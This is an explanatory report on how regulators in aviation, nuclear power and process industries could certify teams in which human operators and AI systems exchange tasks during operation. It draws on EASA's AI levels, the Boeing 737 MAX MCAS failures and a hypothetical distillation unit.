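# Certifying Teams of People and AI in Safety-Critical Industry

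## What is being certified when a person and an AI share a job?

In aviation, nuclear power, chemical processing and rail transport, a failure during ordinary operation can kill people, so an operation generally may not begin until an authority or assessor has accepted that it is safe. Equipment, staff and companies came to be approved separately, each with its own examiners and paperwork. Designers decided in advance which part of the work the person would do, and the examiners took that as given. Some AI systems can now take over part of an operator's job in the middle of a shift and give it back an hour later. An authority asked to approve such an arrangement has to decide whether it is approving the machine, the person, their employer, or the way the person and the machine work together.

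### Certification and the evidence behind it

Certification is formal acceptance, by an authority or a body it has empowered, that something meets stated safety requirements. The term covers licences, permits and other approvals. *Regulation (EC) No 216/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), the basic European aviation law until 2018, used it for formal recognition that equipment, organisations or people met the rules. Certification holds only for a declared set of conditions, called the operational domain. The more harm a failure could do, the more evidence certification requires. Regulators grade this requirement in assurance levels, so software whose failure could bring down an aircraft needs far more evidence than software that runs the cabin lights.

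Much of the evidence may reach the authority as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the fire at King's Cross and the accident at Clapham. The regulator sets goals, and the company, which knows the plant, argues how it meets them. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), asks for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. For example, a company might claim that reactor fuel will keep its fission products contained in normal operation and foreseeable faults. The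 evidence would include calculations, test results and data on human performance, and the argument would explain how they support the claim. A review after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 warned that safety cases can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

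Independent assessment is the examination of safety evidence by people who neither produced it nor depend on its acceptance. Nuclear power can have two such assessments. International standards call for independent verification of the operator's safety assessment, and the regulator's own specialists then assess what the operator submits. ONR calls its specialists' work a fundamental part of its job. With AI, an authority may lack the skills to do its own assessment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggested to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that they ask early on what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment.

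Under staged approval, an authority gives permission in steps. Each step limits use and requires evidence before the next. A British nuclear plant should have an adequate safety case before each new stage of its life, from design through construction and operation to decommissioning. ONR accepts that a case at the early design stage will be mostly principles and intentions, while a case for operation should have fully developed arguments and evidence. The licence holder must also review the case periodically, and ONR expects no more than ten years between reviews unless it has a robust reason.

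### Three approvals, and what falls between them

To approve equipment, regulators assess its design before any particular crew uses it. In European aviation, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires a type certificate for the design of a product such as an aircraft or engine, and later changes to the design need certification too. The nearest equivalent in the British nuclear industry is the Design Acceptance Confirmation, which marks the successful end of a Generic Design Assessment. This assessment allows ONR to examine a new reactor design before anyone holds a licence to operate it.

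In aviation, a pilot holds a licence with a type rating for the particular aircraft. Nuclear practice varies by country. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators individually. In Britain, the site operator itself appoints the people who control and supervise its safety-related operations as Duly Authorised Persons, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists records of these appointments among the evidence supporting a typical safety case.

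The organisation needs its own approval. An airline must hold an air operator certificate, which shows that it has the management, procedures, training and maintenance arrangements to fly commercially. A British nuclear company must hold a site licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and one licence condition requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

None of these approvals is mainly about how the person and the machine interact, though each takes some account of it. A type certificate rests on assumptions about what the crew will do. A licence examiner watches a candidate work with the equipment, but passes or fails only the candidate. Some of the faults that worry regulators about AI arise in the interaction itself. EASA warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not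 enough. Over-trust develops while the person and the machine work together, so testing the machine alone will not reveal it, and neither will examining the person on conventional equipment.

Organisation approval comes closest to covering the interaction between person and AI, but how close depends on what the rules count as part of "the system". EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives two definitions. The one used by engineers of airborne equipment, from the guideline ARP4761, describes inter-related items arranged to perform a function, which does not obviously include the pilot. European air traffic rules define a "functional system" as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment, and the authority approves a change to that combination as a whole. An air traffic service that introduced an AI assistant would therefore have to justify controllers, procedures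 and software together. Nuclear safety cases can also cover the interaction, since ONR expects them to represent plant, people and processes accurately and to substantiate claims about human actions as well as engineering.

So a regulator could probably examine the interaction without creating a fourth kind of approval, at least in air traffic control and nuclear power. The harder problem is that a regulator needs a description of the work in order to approve it, and in some arrangements the division of work changes from hour to hour.

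### What counts as a joint team

Here, a joint team means one or more people and an AI system that share an operational job, with at least some tasks that either may perform. This definition is narrower than common usage in research. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compares ten overlapping concepts, including human-machine teaming (a partnership in pursuit of a shared objective) and human-autonomy teaming (in which the members have distinct roles). A person and an autonomous agent whose duties never changed could qualify under both. A handover is the passing of a task from one member to another during operation. Handovers matter more to an approving authority than the partnership does, because each one changes the arrangement the authority has to judge.

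EASA's concept paper also includes the exchange of tasks in its account of teaming. A task can be assigned to the person or the AI system, but never to both at once, and can be reassigned later. During a descent, for example, the AI system might control speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot controls attitude and trim. EASA calls the full set of tasks open to either member the allocation scheme, and the tasks each holds at a given moment the allocation pattern. With one person and one AI system, each exchangeable task doubles the number of possible patterns, so four tasks allow sixteen and ten allow 1,024, though a sensible design would rule many of them out.

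A tool that only advises is not a member of a joint team. Software that suggests a radio frequency to a pilot leaves the decision and the action with the pilot, so EASA's levels of AI class it as assistance rather than teaming. Automation with a fixed function does act, but always on the same task. For example, a controller that holds a tank at a set level leaves the operator's other duties unchanged. A machine working alone has no human colleague it could hand a task to during operation, so its fallback (the person, system or safe state to rely on when the holder of a task fails) has to come from somewhere else.

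Real installations can be borderline cases. If an operator can switch off an AI controller and take over the valves it was moving, the installation only just meets the definition, because the operator and the AI can exchange only that one task.

### Narrow models and general-purpose agents

The AI system in a joint team may be a narrow model trained for one purpose or a general-purpose agent, which is a large language model that takes instructions in ordinary language and has tools to carry them out. Both are hard to check in the way software is usually checked, in which engineers write down what a program must do, break those requirements into smaller ones and verify the program against each. EASA points out that such requirements may not fully describe behaviour a system has learned from data, and that this behaviour may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality or the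 model itself.

For a narrow model, much of the argument depends on the data. Habli and colleagues want the developer to justify the training and test sets, the model's safety requirements and its performance measures. Because the model's purpose is known, an assessor can ask specific questions about the operational domain, such as whether the data for a column controller include the hottest week of the summer or the worst feed the plant accepts. Collecting the answers may be laborious, but it is clear what the evidence has to show.

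A general-purpose model has no such fixed purpose, because its developer did not build it for a particular final system. It also comes with different evidence, such as capability evaluations, independent audits, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Safety cases for the most advanced models have concentrated on misuse and large-scale harm to society. A test showing that a model will not help with a biological weapon does not establish whether it will rank a high-pressure alarm above a trivial one. Language models also produce plausible but false statements, which Habli and colleagues call an open challenge for safety-critical use. They propose joining the developer's evidence to a safety case for the whole system in its setting. That seems right, though it leaves much of the work to whoever puts the model into the plant.

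EASA, the European aviation regulator, is starting with the narrow kind of AI. Its 2024 concept paper covers only models that learn from labelled examples or find patterns in unlabelled data, and only if they have stopped learning by the time of approval. The agency's first formal rule proposal, of November 2025, covers the same techniques, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* lists generative AI among the later extensions. A new draft of the concept paper, released for comment in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). EASA had not yet replied to comments on the rule proposal when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* appeared. An applicant who wanted to put a language-model agent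 in a cockpit would have no settled European standard of evidence to meet.

### A distillation unit as the running example

Chemical plants have gone further than cockpits in one respect, because an AI system has controlled part of a distillation process at the Yokkaichi Plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan for more than four years. The distillation column separates liquids by boiling point to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes because conventional controllers could not balance keeping the liquid level steady against recovering waste heat. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the system learned on a simulator, then spent six months making recommendations that operators entered by hand, and in early 2022 ran the valves itself for 35 days. ENEOS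 Materials formally adopted it in 2023, as the company and the system's supplier announced in Yokogawa (2023).

The operators can stop the AI at any time and return to ordinary control, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remain active. During the 35-day run, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The colleague describes the calls in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Yokogawa also sponsored the Control Global coverage, so both accounts deserve some caution as evidence of how well the system works. The calls are more persuasive, because they are awkward for a supplier to publish and a test of the algorithm alone would not have produced them.

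The running example is a hypothetical distillation unit in which the AI has a wider job. Two operators run the unit from a control room and share the work with an AI system, which may be a narrow model or a language-model agent. The AI system can adjust setpoints, the target values for temperature, pressure, level and flow that ordinary controllers then hold. It can group related alarms and rank them by urgency. It can also take tasks from the operators or return them. On a quiet night, for example, it might look after the column's level and heating while the operators prepare for a change of feed, and one of them might take the heating back when the new feed arrives. A separate automatic shutdown system, with its own sensors and valves, halts the process when a measurement such as pressure passes a fixed limit, no matter who is handling which task.

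## Which fixed human roles do certification methods assume?

Standards for safety-critical equipment describe the people who will work with it as well as the equipment. Sometimes the description is a requirement, and sometimes it sits in a definition or in a note on how to grade a risk. Five assumptions recur across aviation, nuclear power, process plants and road vehicles:

- Designers divide the work between people and machines before operation begins.
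- A trained person is available as the fallback and responds within a known time.
- Competence belongs to an individual, and an examiner certifies it apart from the machine.
- The person's skill stays as it was when the system passed its validation.
- One identifiable person is accountable for each task.

A joint team strains all five, though not equally. The law imposes some of them, while others are just the usual way of working.

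### Dividing the work at design time

NUREG-0711, the guide that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff use to review the human side of a control-room design, gives the clearest statement of fixed human roles. An applicant lists the functions that keep the plant safe, such as removing heat from the reactor core, and assigns each one to people, automatic systems or a combination. The later steps build on this assignment, called function allocation. Task analysis identifies what the operators must do to carry out their share, and the results determine how many operators the plant needs, what their displays show and what their training covers.

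IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants, include a similar step early in a project. After the hazard analysis, designers allocate each safety function to a particular system or other safeguard. IEC 61511 calls these safeguards protection layers. The layers protecting a column from excess pressure might be the ordinary pressure controller, an operator responding to an alarm, the automatic shutdown and a relief valve. IEC 61508 allows a person to be part of a safety-related system, but the designers still decide beforehand what that person will do.

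Suppose the safety analysis of the hypothetical distillation unit relies on an operator to cut the steam when a high-pressure alarm sounds. The analyst assumed the operator would already be controlling the heating. If the AI system is controlling it instead, the operator must notice this, take back control and then cut the steam. Nobody analysed this longer task, which can go wrong in more ways.

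The number of possible handovers grows even faster than the number of allocation patterns. Four exchangeable tasks allow sixteen patterns, and in each one any of the four tasks could be handed over next, which gives 64 possible handovers of a single task. With ten tasks there are 10,240. Designers can prohibit most of these handovers, but the analysis has to cover the rest.

Handovers can also undo the separation between protection layers. An operator who has taken over the heating and set it too high is poorly placed to catch that mistake when the alarm sounds. The same operator would have been a more independent check if the AI system had been controlling the heating. The safety analysis may therefore be right about the alarm response under one division of tasks and wrong under another.

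### A trained person who responds in time

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets the assurance level partly by how well drivers can respond to a fault. An analyst grades each hazardous event for severity, for how often the driving situation occurs, and for controllability, which is the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. A fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation requires the highest assurance level, D, if fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. If at least 99% could, the level drops to B and the manufacturer needs less evidence.

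The analyst may assume that the driver is fit to drive, holds a licence and obeys the law. For the middle class of controllability, in which at least 90% of drivers can cope, the standard accepts a trial in which all 20 drivers succeed. That result shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least about 85% of drivers would succeed.

In aircraft safety assessments, the manufacturer grades each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the grade determines how rare the failure must be. The crew's response affects the grade, because a failure that pilots can easily correct does less harm. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, a manufacturer may rely on a crew action in the assessment if an evaluation shows that pilots can manage it without neglecting other safety tasks and without "exceptional pilot skill or strength".

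A related rule, § 25.1302, covers cockpit equipment. The manufacturer must show that "qualified flightcrew members trained in their use" can safely do their tasks with it. The FAA's guidance on that rule, *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), includes assumptions about what a crew can do.

Habli and colleagues observe that partial automation has generally relied on human oversight as a central safeguard. This safeguard is hard to assess for a joint team because a person's response time depends on the situation. An operator who has been adjusting the column's heating for an hour will probably react to a pressure rise faster than one who gave the heating to the AI system at midnight and has been preparing a feed change since. An applicant would therefore need a response time for each allocation pattern, or one slow enough for the worst pattern.

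### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can depend on such a figure. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The software involved contained no AI. It took a sensor reading, looked up a value in a table and moved part of the tail.

Boeing had fitted larger engines, which tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

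Boeing graded unintended MCAS operation in the normal range of flight as major, two grades below catastrophic. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a recommendation report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, connects that grade to assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, counter it with ordinary use of the controls, trim away the extra force at once, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing made the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

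The expected response time was also based on FAA guidance. To examine the certification, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes a common allowance of one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over one degree, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. Boeing also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each.

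Boeing checked the grade with pilots in an engineering simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding in a false sensor reading. The pilots felt the force on the control column and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, but they got none of the other warnings that a false reading would have set off.

In service, the crews got those warnings together. On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. Later in the flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each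 input, but the last few only partly.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After several MCAS inputs, the captain switched off the electric trim. The problem returned when he switched it back on, so he switched it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the crew apparently switched off the electric trim after the second MCAS input, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the control column to hold it level. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

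The three crews responded differently, and the NTSB found that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in the announcement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The board made seven recommendations to the FAA, including re-examining the assumed pilot responses on the MAX and other airliners, developing proper methods for validating such assumptions, and setting standards for displays that help pilots find the most urgent problem.

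JATR looked for the research behind the four seconds and found none. The three-second reaction time dated from 1968 guidance, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. It was an instruction to test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming and how to respond, but manufacturers seemed to have turned it into a design assumption about all other pilots. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events they expected. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its recognition time only if it assumed less than one second.

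The Lion Air flight included something like a series of handovers, although MCAS was not a team member in the sense used here. The pilots took back control of the stabiliser each time they used their switches, and the software could take control again five seconds after they stopped. Nobody had agreed to these exchanges, and nothing in the cockpit identified them as handovers.

### Delegated certification and the later rule changes

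The FAA had authorised a unit inside Boeing to make many of the certification findings on its behalf, under the Organization Designation Authorization programme. Most aviation authorities delegate some work like this because it gives them access to more expertise. According to JATR, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, only 24 of whom were engineers. Those engineers covered five Boeing aircraft programmes. The FAA first delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, then delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated those too.

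Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but separate groups received only fragments of information about it. Boeing did not regard the system as novel, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds but did not update the system safety assessment to match. Boeing also did not identify MCAS as needing a check against § 25.1302, so nobody designed human factors tests for it. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA, and layers of company procedure that made it harder for them to speak directly to FAA engineers.

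The panel did not object to delegation as long as the regulator stays involved, and it believed that more FAA involvement would probably have produced a safer MCAS. It is plausible that more involvement would have prevented the reliance on one sensor. It is less obvious that it would have corrected the four-second response time, which came from the FAA's own guidance. Even a reviewer with no ties to Boeing could have confirmed that the company had followed the guidance and approved the wrong number.

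FAA (2022), the agency's review of the MAX's return to service, treats MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser as separate safety issues. The redesigned system compares both sensors and acts only once for each high reading. It also cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. These changes make the aircraft less dependent on the pilots responding quickly, which is a surer remedy than estimating their response time more accurately.

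Congress changed the rules on delegation in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Except for routine tasks, the FAA may no longer delegate a finding of compliance for a critical design feature of an airliner until it has itself reviewed and validated the underlying human factors assumptions. A feature is critical if its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. This is somewhat circular, because a manufacturer's view of how bad a failure could be may already include optimistic assumptions about how the crew would respond.

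The FAA also revised its main rule on system safety, as the panel had urged. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since September 2024, is mostly about latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. The four NTSB recommendations it lists as addressed date from 1999 to 2014, and none comes from the MAX report. The accompanying guidance, AC 25.1309-1B, deals more directly with crews. Under this guidance, manufacturers should consider what information the pilots have, how complex their action is and how long it takes. If manufacturers cannot validate a critical assumption, they should build in extra margin or show that the result does not depend on it. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors.

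Manufacturers have tried to supply some of the missing methods. The *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) lists papers on the MAX recommendations, on predicting crew errors and on choosing representative pilots for tests. The last of these, *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, says that existing guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing these pilots. When used for certification, the error-prediction method in GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) covers only the errors of a qualified flight crew in the cockpit. It would have to be extended to cover mistakes by an AI system that shared the crew's work.

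### Competence that belongs to one person

Examiners assess pilots and reactor operators without reassessing the equipment, and the people who approve a cockpit assume that a qualified crew will use it. This division is efficient because an airline can hire any pilot with the right rating, and a manufacturer does not need to know who will be flying.

It works only if both sides understand the equipment in the same way, and with the 737 MAX they did not. During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of the function and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn about it. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience of the previous 737 model, but JATR noted that the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone directly to the MAX.

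In a joint team, the equipment can change more often and less visibly. An operator might qualify with one version of the AI system, then find that a retrained version returns control of the heating later than the old one did. The operator's certificate would still be valid, even though some of the knowledge it certified, such as a sense of when the AI system is getting into difficulty, was specific to the old version.

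The AI system has no operator's licence. The evidence for its competence is in the equipment approval, so the operator and the AI system may do the same task on one team after passing tests that have little in common. For example, an examiner may have watched the operator control a simulated column during a change of feed, while the AI system may have qualified by keeping its average temperature error below a limit over a year of recorded data. An assessor could not tell from these results whether the task is equally safe when either of them does it, or whether it is safe during a handover between them.

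### Skill that stays as it was at validation

Applicants for nuclear plant licenses finish their human factors work with an integrated system validation, which tests crew, interface, procedures and plant together, usually in a full simulator. If these recently trained crews perform well, applicants assume in the safety argument that this performance is typical of the years that follow.

Because skills fade, regulators set minimum amounts of practice. A US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep their licence active. Airline pilots generally need three take-offs and landings within 90 days. These rules work well when people on duty do the work themselves. But if the AI system usually runs the heating on the distillation unit, an operator could work every shift for a year and hardly ever control it by hand.

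Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, explained the problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. Designers automate a job partly because they think people are unreliable at it. They then leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and people do both badly after long periods with nothing to do.

Physical skill is part of the reason. An experienced operator moving a process to a new level makes a few well-judged adjustments, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and the process swings around its target. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for several years may become inexperienced again. People also recall knowledge more slowly when they seldom use it. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and Bainbridge described some who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to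 get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way, and this tends to happen when something has gone wrong and the work requires more skill than usual. She argued that the most reliable automatic systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because they give operators the least practice.

Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. The ENEOS operators who telephoned to question the AI's valve movements belong to the earlier generation, since they used to adjust those valves themselves. A recruit who had only seen the AI run the column would probably have less reason to find its movements odd.

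Joint teams have an advantage over full automation here because tasks can go back to the operator for practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, which an allocation scheme could require. But practice during normal operation only partly prepares operators for a serious fault, and in simulators they can practice only the faults that someone has anticipated. Her paper also reasons from studies of operators in general and doesn't give a rate at which skill declines. An assessor who accepts the argument still has to find out how many hours of manual control are enough for this column and its operators.

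### One person who answers for each task

In US aviation, 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" on it. In nuclear power, the federal rule 10 CFR 50.54 bars a plant from letting anyone but a licensed operator manipulate the reactor's controls, with a narrow exception for trainees and others under supervision. Rules like these are meant to let somebody make decisions in an emergency without an argument.

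Certification methods that assume fixed human roles become harder to apply when a task has recently changed hands. For example, the AI system on a distillation unit might raise the heating for half an hour, run into conditions it cannot handle and return the task to an operator. If the pressure alarm sounds twenty seconds later, the record will correctly list the operator as controlling the heating at the time, even though the operator did not cause the problem and had almost no time to correct it.

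The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this kind of outcome in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there misread the state of the reactor partly because a valve was stuck open while a light on their panel showed only that it had received the signal to close.

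Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents, so it cannot establish how often people end up in this position, and it does not require that anyone put them there on purpose. Its main use in certification is to test a proposed allocation of tasks. If the safety argument names a person as responsible for a task, an assessor can check whether that person would have the information, time and means to do it. The operator with twenty seconds would fail this check, even if a signed procedure assigns them the heating. EASA counts shared operational authority among the challenges that human-AI teaming creates.

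### Teams that already exchange tasks

Certification has handled changing roles before. On an airliner, the pilot flying controls the aircraft's path while the pilot monitoring watches the instruments, works the radio and reads the checklists. The two usually alternate from one flight to the next, and they can also swap in the air. To swap, they use set phrases: one pilot offers the controls, the other says they have them, and the first confirms it. The captain stays in command whoever is flying, and regulators do not treat the aircraft as a new design when the pilots swap roles.

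When pilots skip the formula for handing over control, they can be confused about who is flying. In the last minutes of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the pilot in the left seat announced that he was taking control. The pilot in the right seat took it back almost at once without saying so.

Role exchange between pilots is good evidence that an authority can approve more than one allocation of roles in advance, but weaker evidence that it can do so for a person and an AI system. Both pilots are rated for the aircraft. Each has done the other's job and knows roughly what the other can see, what they find difficult and how they look when overloaded. An AI system could easily learn the standard wording for an exchange, but it would be much harder to give it the shared background that makes the exchange reliable between pilots.

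European air traffic control offers a different kind of precedent. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373 treats procedures, human resources and equipment together as a functional system. An air traffic services provider that changes any part of this system must assess the change and how it interacts with the rest of the system and with its operating environment. The assessment must also cover the transition into service and any planned operation with part of the system out of action. The authority then decides whether to review the change, based on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the safety argument is to be complex or unfamiliar.

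JATR, the international panel on the MAX, similarly recommended judging each aircraft change against the whole aircraft system, including the flight and maintenance crews. Approving people and equipment together is therefore already law in one part of aviation and recommended for another. The European regulation obliges the provider to consider how controllers and software interact, but it gives no method for doing so when tasks move between them, and controllers are still licensed individually.

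### Which assumptions are firm

The division of work is fixed mostly by habit. Under NUREG-0711, people and automation can share functions, and the applicant should keep the analysis up to date for the life of the plant. The NRC reviewer needs a documented allocation, which a set of permitted patterns could provide if somebody analysed every pattern. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 are stricter about safety functions, each of which must have a designated system or safeguard that achieves a stated reduction in risk. For the distillation unit, it is therefore sensible to let ordinary control tasks pass between people and automation but keep the automatic shutdown out of the allocation scheme.

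Certification methods also assume, out of habit, that a person's skill stays constant. Regulators have already partly dropped this assumption by requiring recent practice and repeated checks. Under the same principle, they could count hours of manual control instead of hours on duty.

An applicant who claims safety credit for a timely human response must show that the person can do what the safety argument requires. But applicants do not have to claim that credit. A car manufacturer can instead grade a hazard as uncontrollable and accept the higher assurance level, and Boeing's redesign of MCAS similarly reduced reliance on a timely pilot response. The four-second figure was only custom, and it lasted so long because it had come to look like a requirement.

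The law requires individual licensing in aviation and in US nuclear power. Giving it up would be a mistake, because a team certificate would be of little use when one operator is ill. The law does not prevent an authority from also examining people together with the AI system they will work with. Simulator checks of airline crews already come close to this, though the equipment in them has no tasks of its own.

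Accountability is the most firmly fixed of the five. Under present rules, an AI system cannot be a pilot in command or hold a reactor operator's licence, so a person must remain accountable for the AI system's work. A team of people and AI can meet that requirement if the accountable person keeps real authority over every handover, much as a captain does while the first officer flies.

One weakness in the rules would let a joint team avoid most of these questions. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, FAA guidance determines whether the change is "substantial" enough to require a new type certificate. JATR found that the guidance concentrated on large structural changes and did not count changes in software or in the crew's role. Under such guidance, a new wing could require a new certificate, while a software update that allowed half the pilots' tasks to be reassigned might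 be approved as an amendment.

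## How does aviation guidance treat roles that shift during operation?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written guidance on tasks that pass between people and AI during a flight or an air traffic controller's shift, a situation that older methods leave out. The guidance is in the second issue of the agency's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. The paper sets objectives for the applicant (the company seeking approval) and often describes how EASA expects the applicant to meet them. It is not binding, but EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for new features that existing rules do not cover.

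### Levels of authority

EASA classifies an AI system by what it does and how much authority it leaves to the person using it, the "end user". Authority means being able to decide without the other team member's approval. The classification builds on a 2000 model by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens that divides work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

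| Level | What the AI system does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers, organises or predicts information | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision, for example by suggesting a radio frequency | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the person's direction, for example by setting up the aircraft for an approach | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision, as a virtual co-pilot would | Partial |
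| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while a person can step in after an alert, as with a fleet of drones | Limited |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Decides and acts with nobody overseeing it | Not applicable |

At Level 2A, the person can check every decision and intervene in every action. At Level 2B, they can still intervene in every action, but the AI system makes some decisions relatively independently. Suppose the AI system on the hypothetical distillation unit decides to raise the column's heating. At 2A, an operator could check that decision before the system acted on it, whereas at 2B the operator might learn of it only when the steam valve began to open, and would then have to decide whether to intervene.

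The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is less clear. EASA's overview says that the person carries out every action at Level 1, but a note in the detailed classification allows some automatic action. The classification therefore depends largely on whether the AI system makes decisions. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

A system keeps the same level throughout its operation, even when tasks move between people and the AI. EASA assigns each system the highest level that any of its capabilities reaches, because the level helps determine which objectives apply. On the distillation unit, ranking alarms would be 1A and exchanging control of the heating would be 2B, so the whole AI system would be 2B, even on nights when the operators controlled the heating themselves. The rule is sensible because an authority could hardly impose new requirements at each handover.

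EASA also warns against dividing the system too finely. A small internal function that nobody is meant to supervise might look like Level 3 when considered on its own, even though a person closely controls the task it supports. Applicants should instead classify the larger tasks on which the person and the AI system interact.

### Fixed schemes and moving patterns

In cooperation, at Level 2A, the AI system helps the person achieve their own goal. It follows a predefined division of tasks and reports what it is doing. The two do not need a shared understanding of the situation. In collaboration, at Level 2B, they pursue a shared goal and need to exchange information about the situation. They can also change their strategy and the division of tasks in real time.

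In EASA's terms, the allocation scheme is fixed at both levels, while the allocation pattern is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B. For example, the scheme for an AI system that manages altitude might give it access only to the flaps, the thrust, the autopilot and the horizontal control surfaces. The pattern could then change during the flight, so that the system controls most of these in the initial climb and only the speed in the cruise.

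On the distillation unit, a 2A design might give the AI system control of the heating during steady running and return it to an operator before every change of feed. A 2B design would let an operator hand over the heating when an alarm elsewhere needed attention. An assessor could examine the 2A design pattern by pattern. For the 2B design, the applicant could still list the tasks and the rules for exchanging them, but could not predict the order in which the patterns would occur.

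Some of EASA's objectives nevertheless apply to every pattern. The applicant should ensure that the AI system has the data it needs in each one, for long enough to form an accurate picture. The system should also be able to diagnose its own faults in any pattern. A company that allows many patterns therefore has more work to do to meet these objectives.

EASA's example of collaboration is a descent in which the AI system controls speed and the pilot controls attitude and trim. The team's goal is to manage the flight profile, and descending is one of the high-level tasks for achieving it. EASA wants each task to be discrete and complete, so the pilot leaves the throttles and airbrakes to the AI system.

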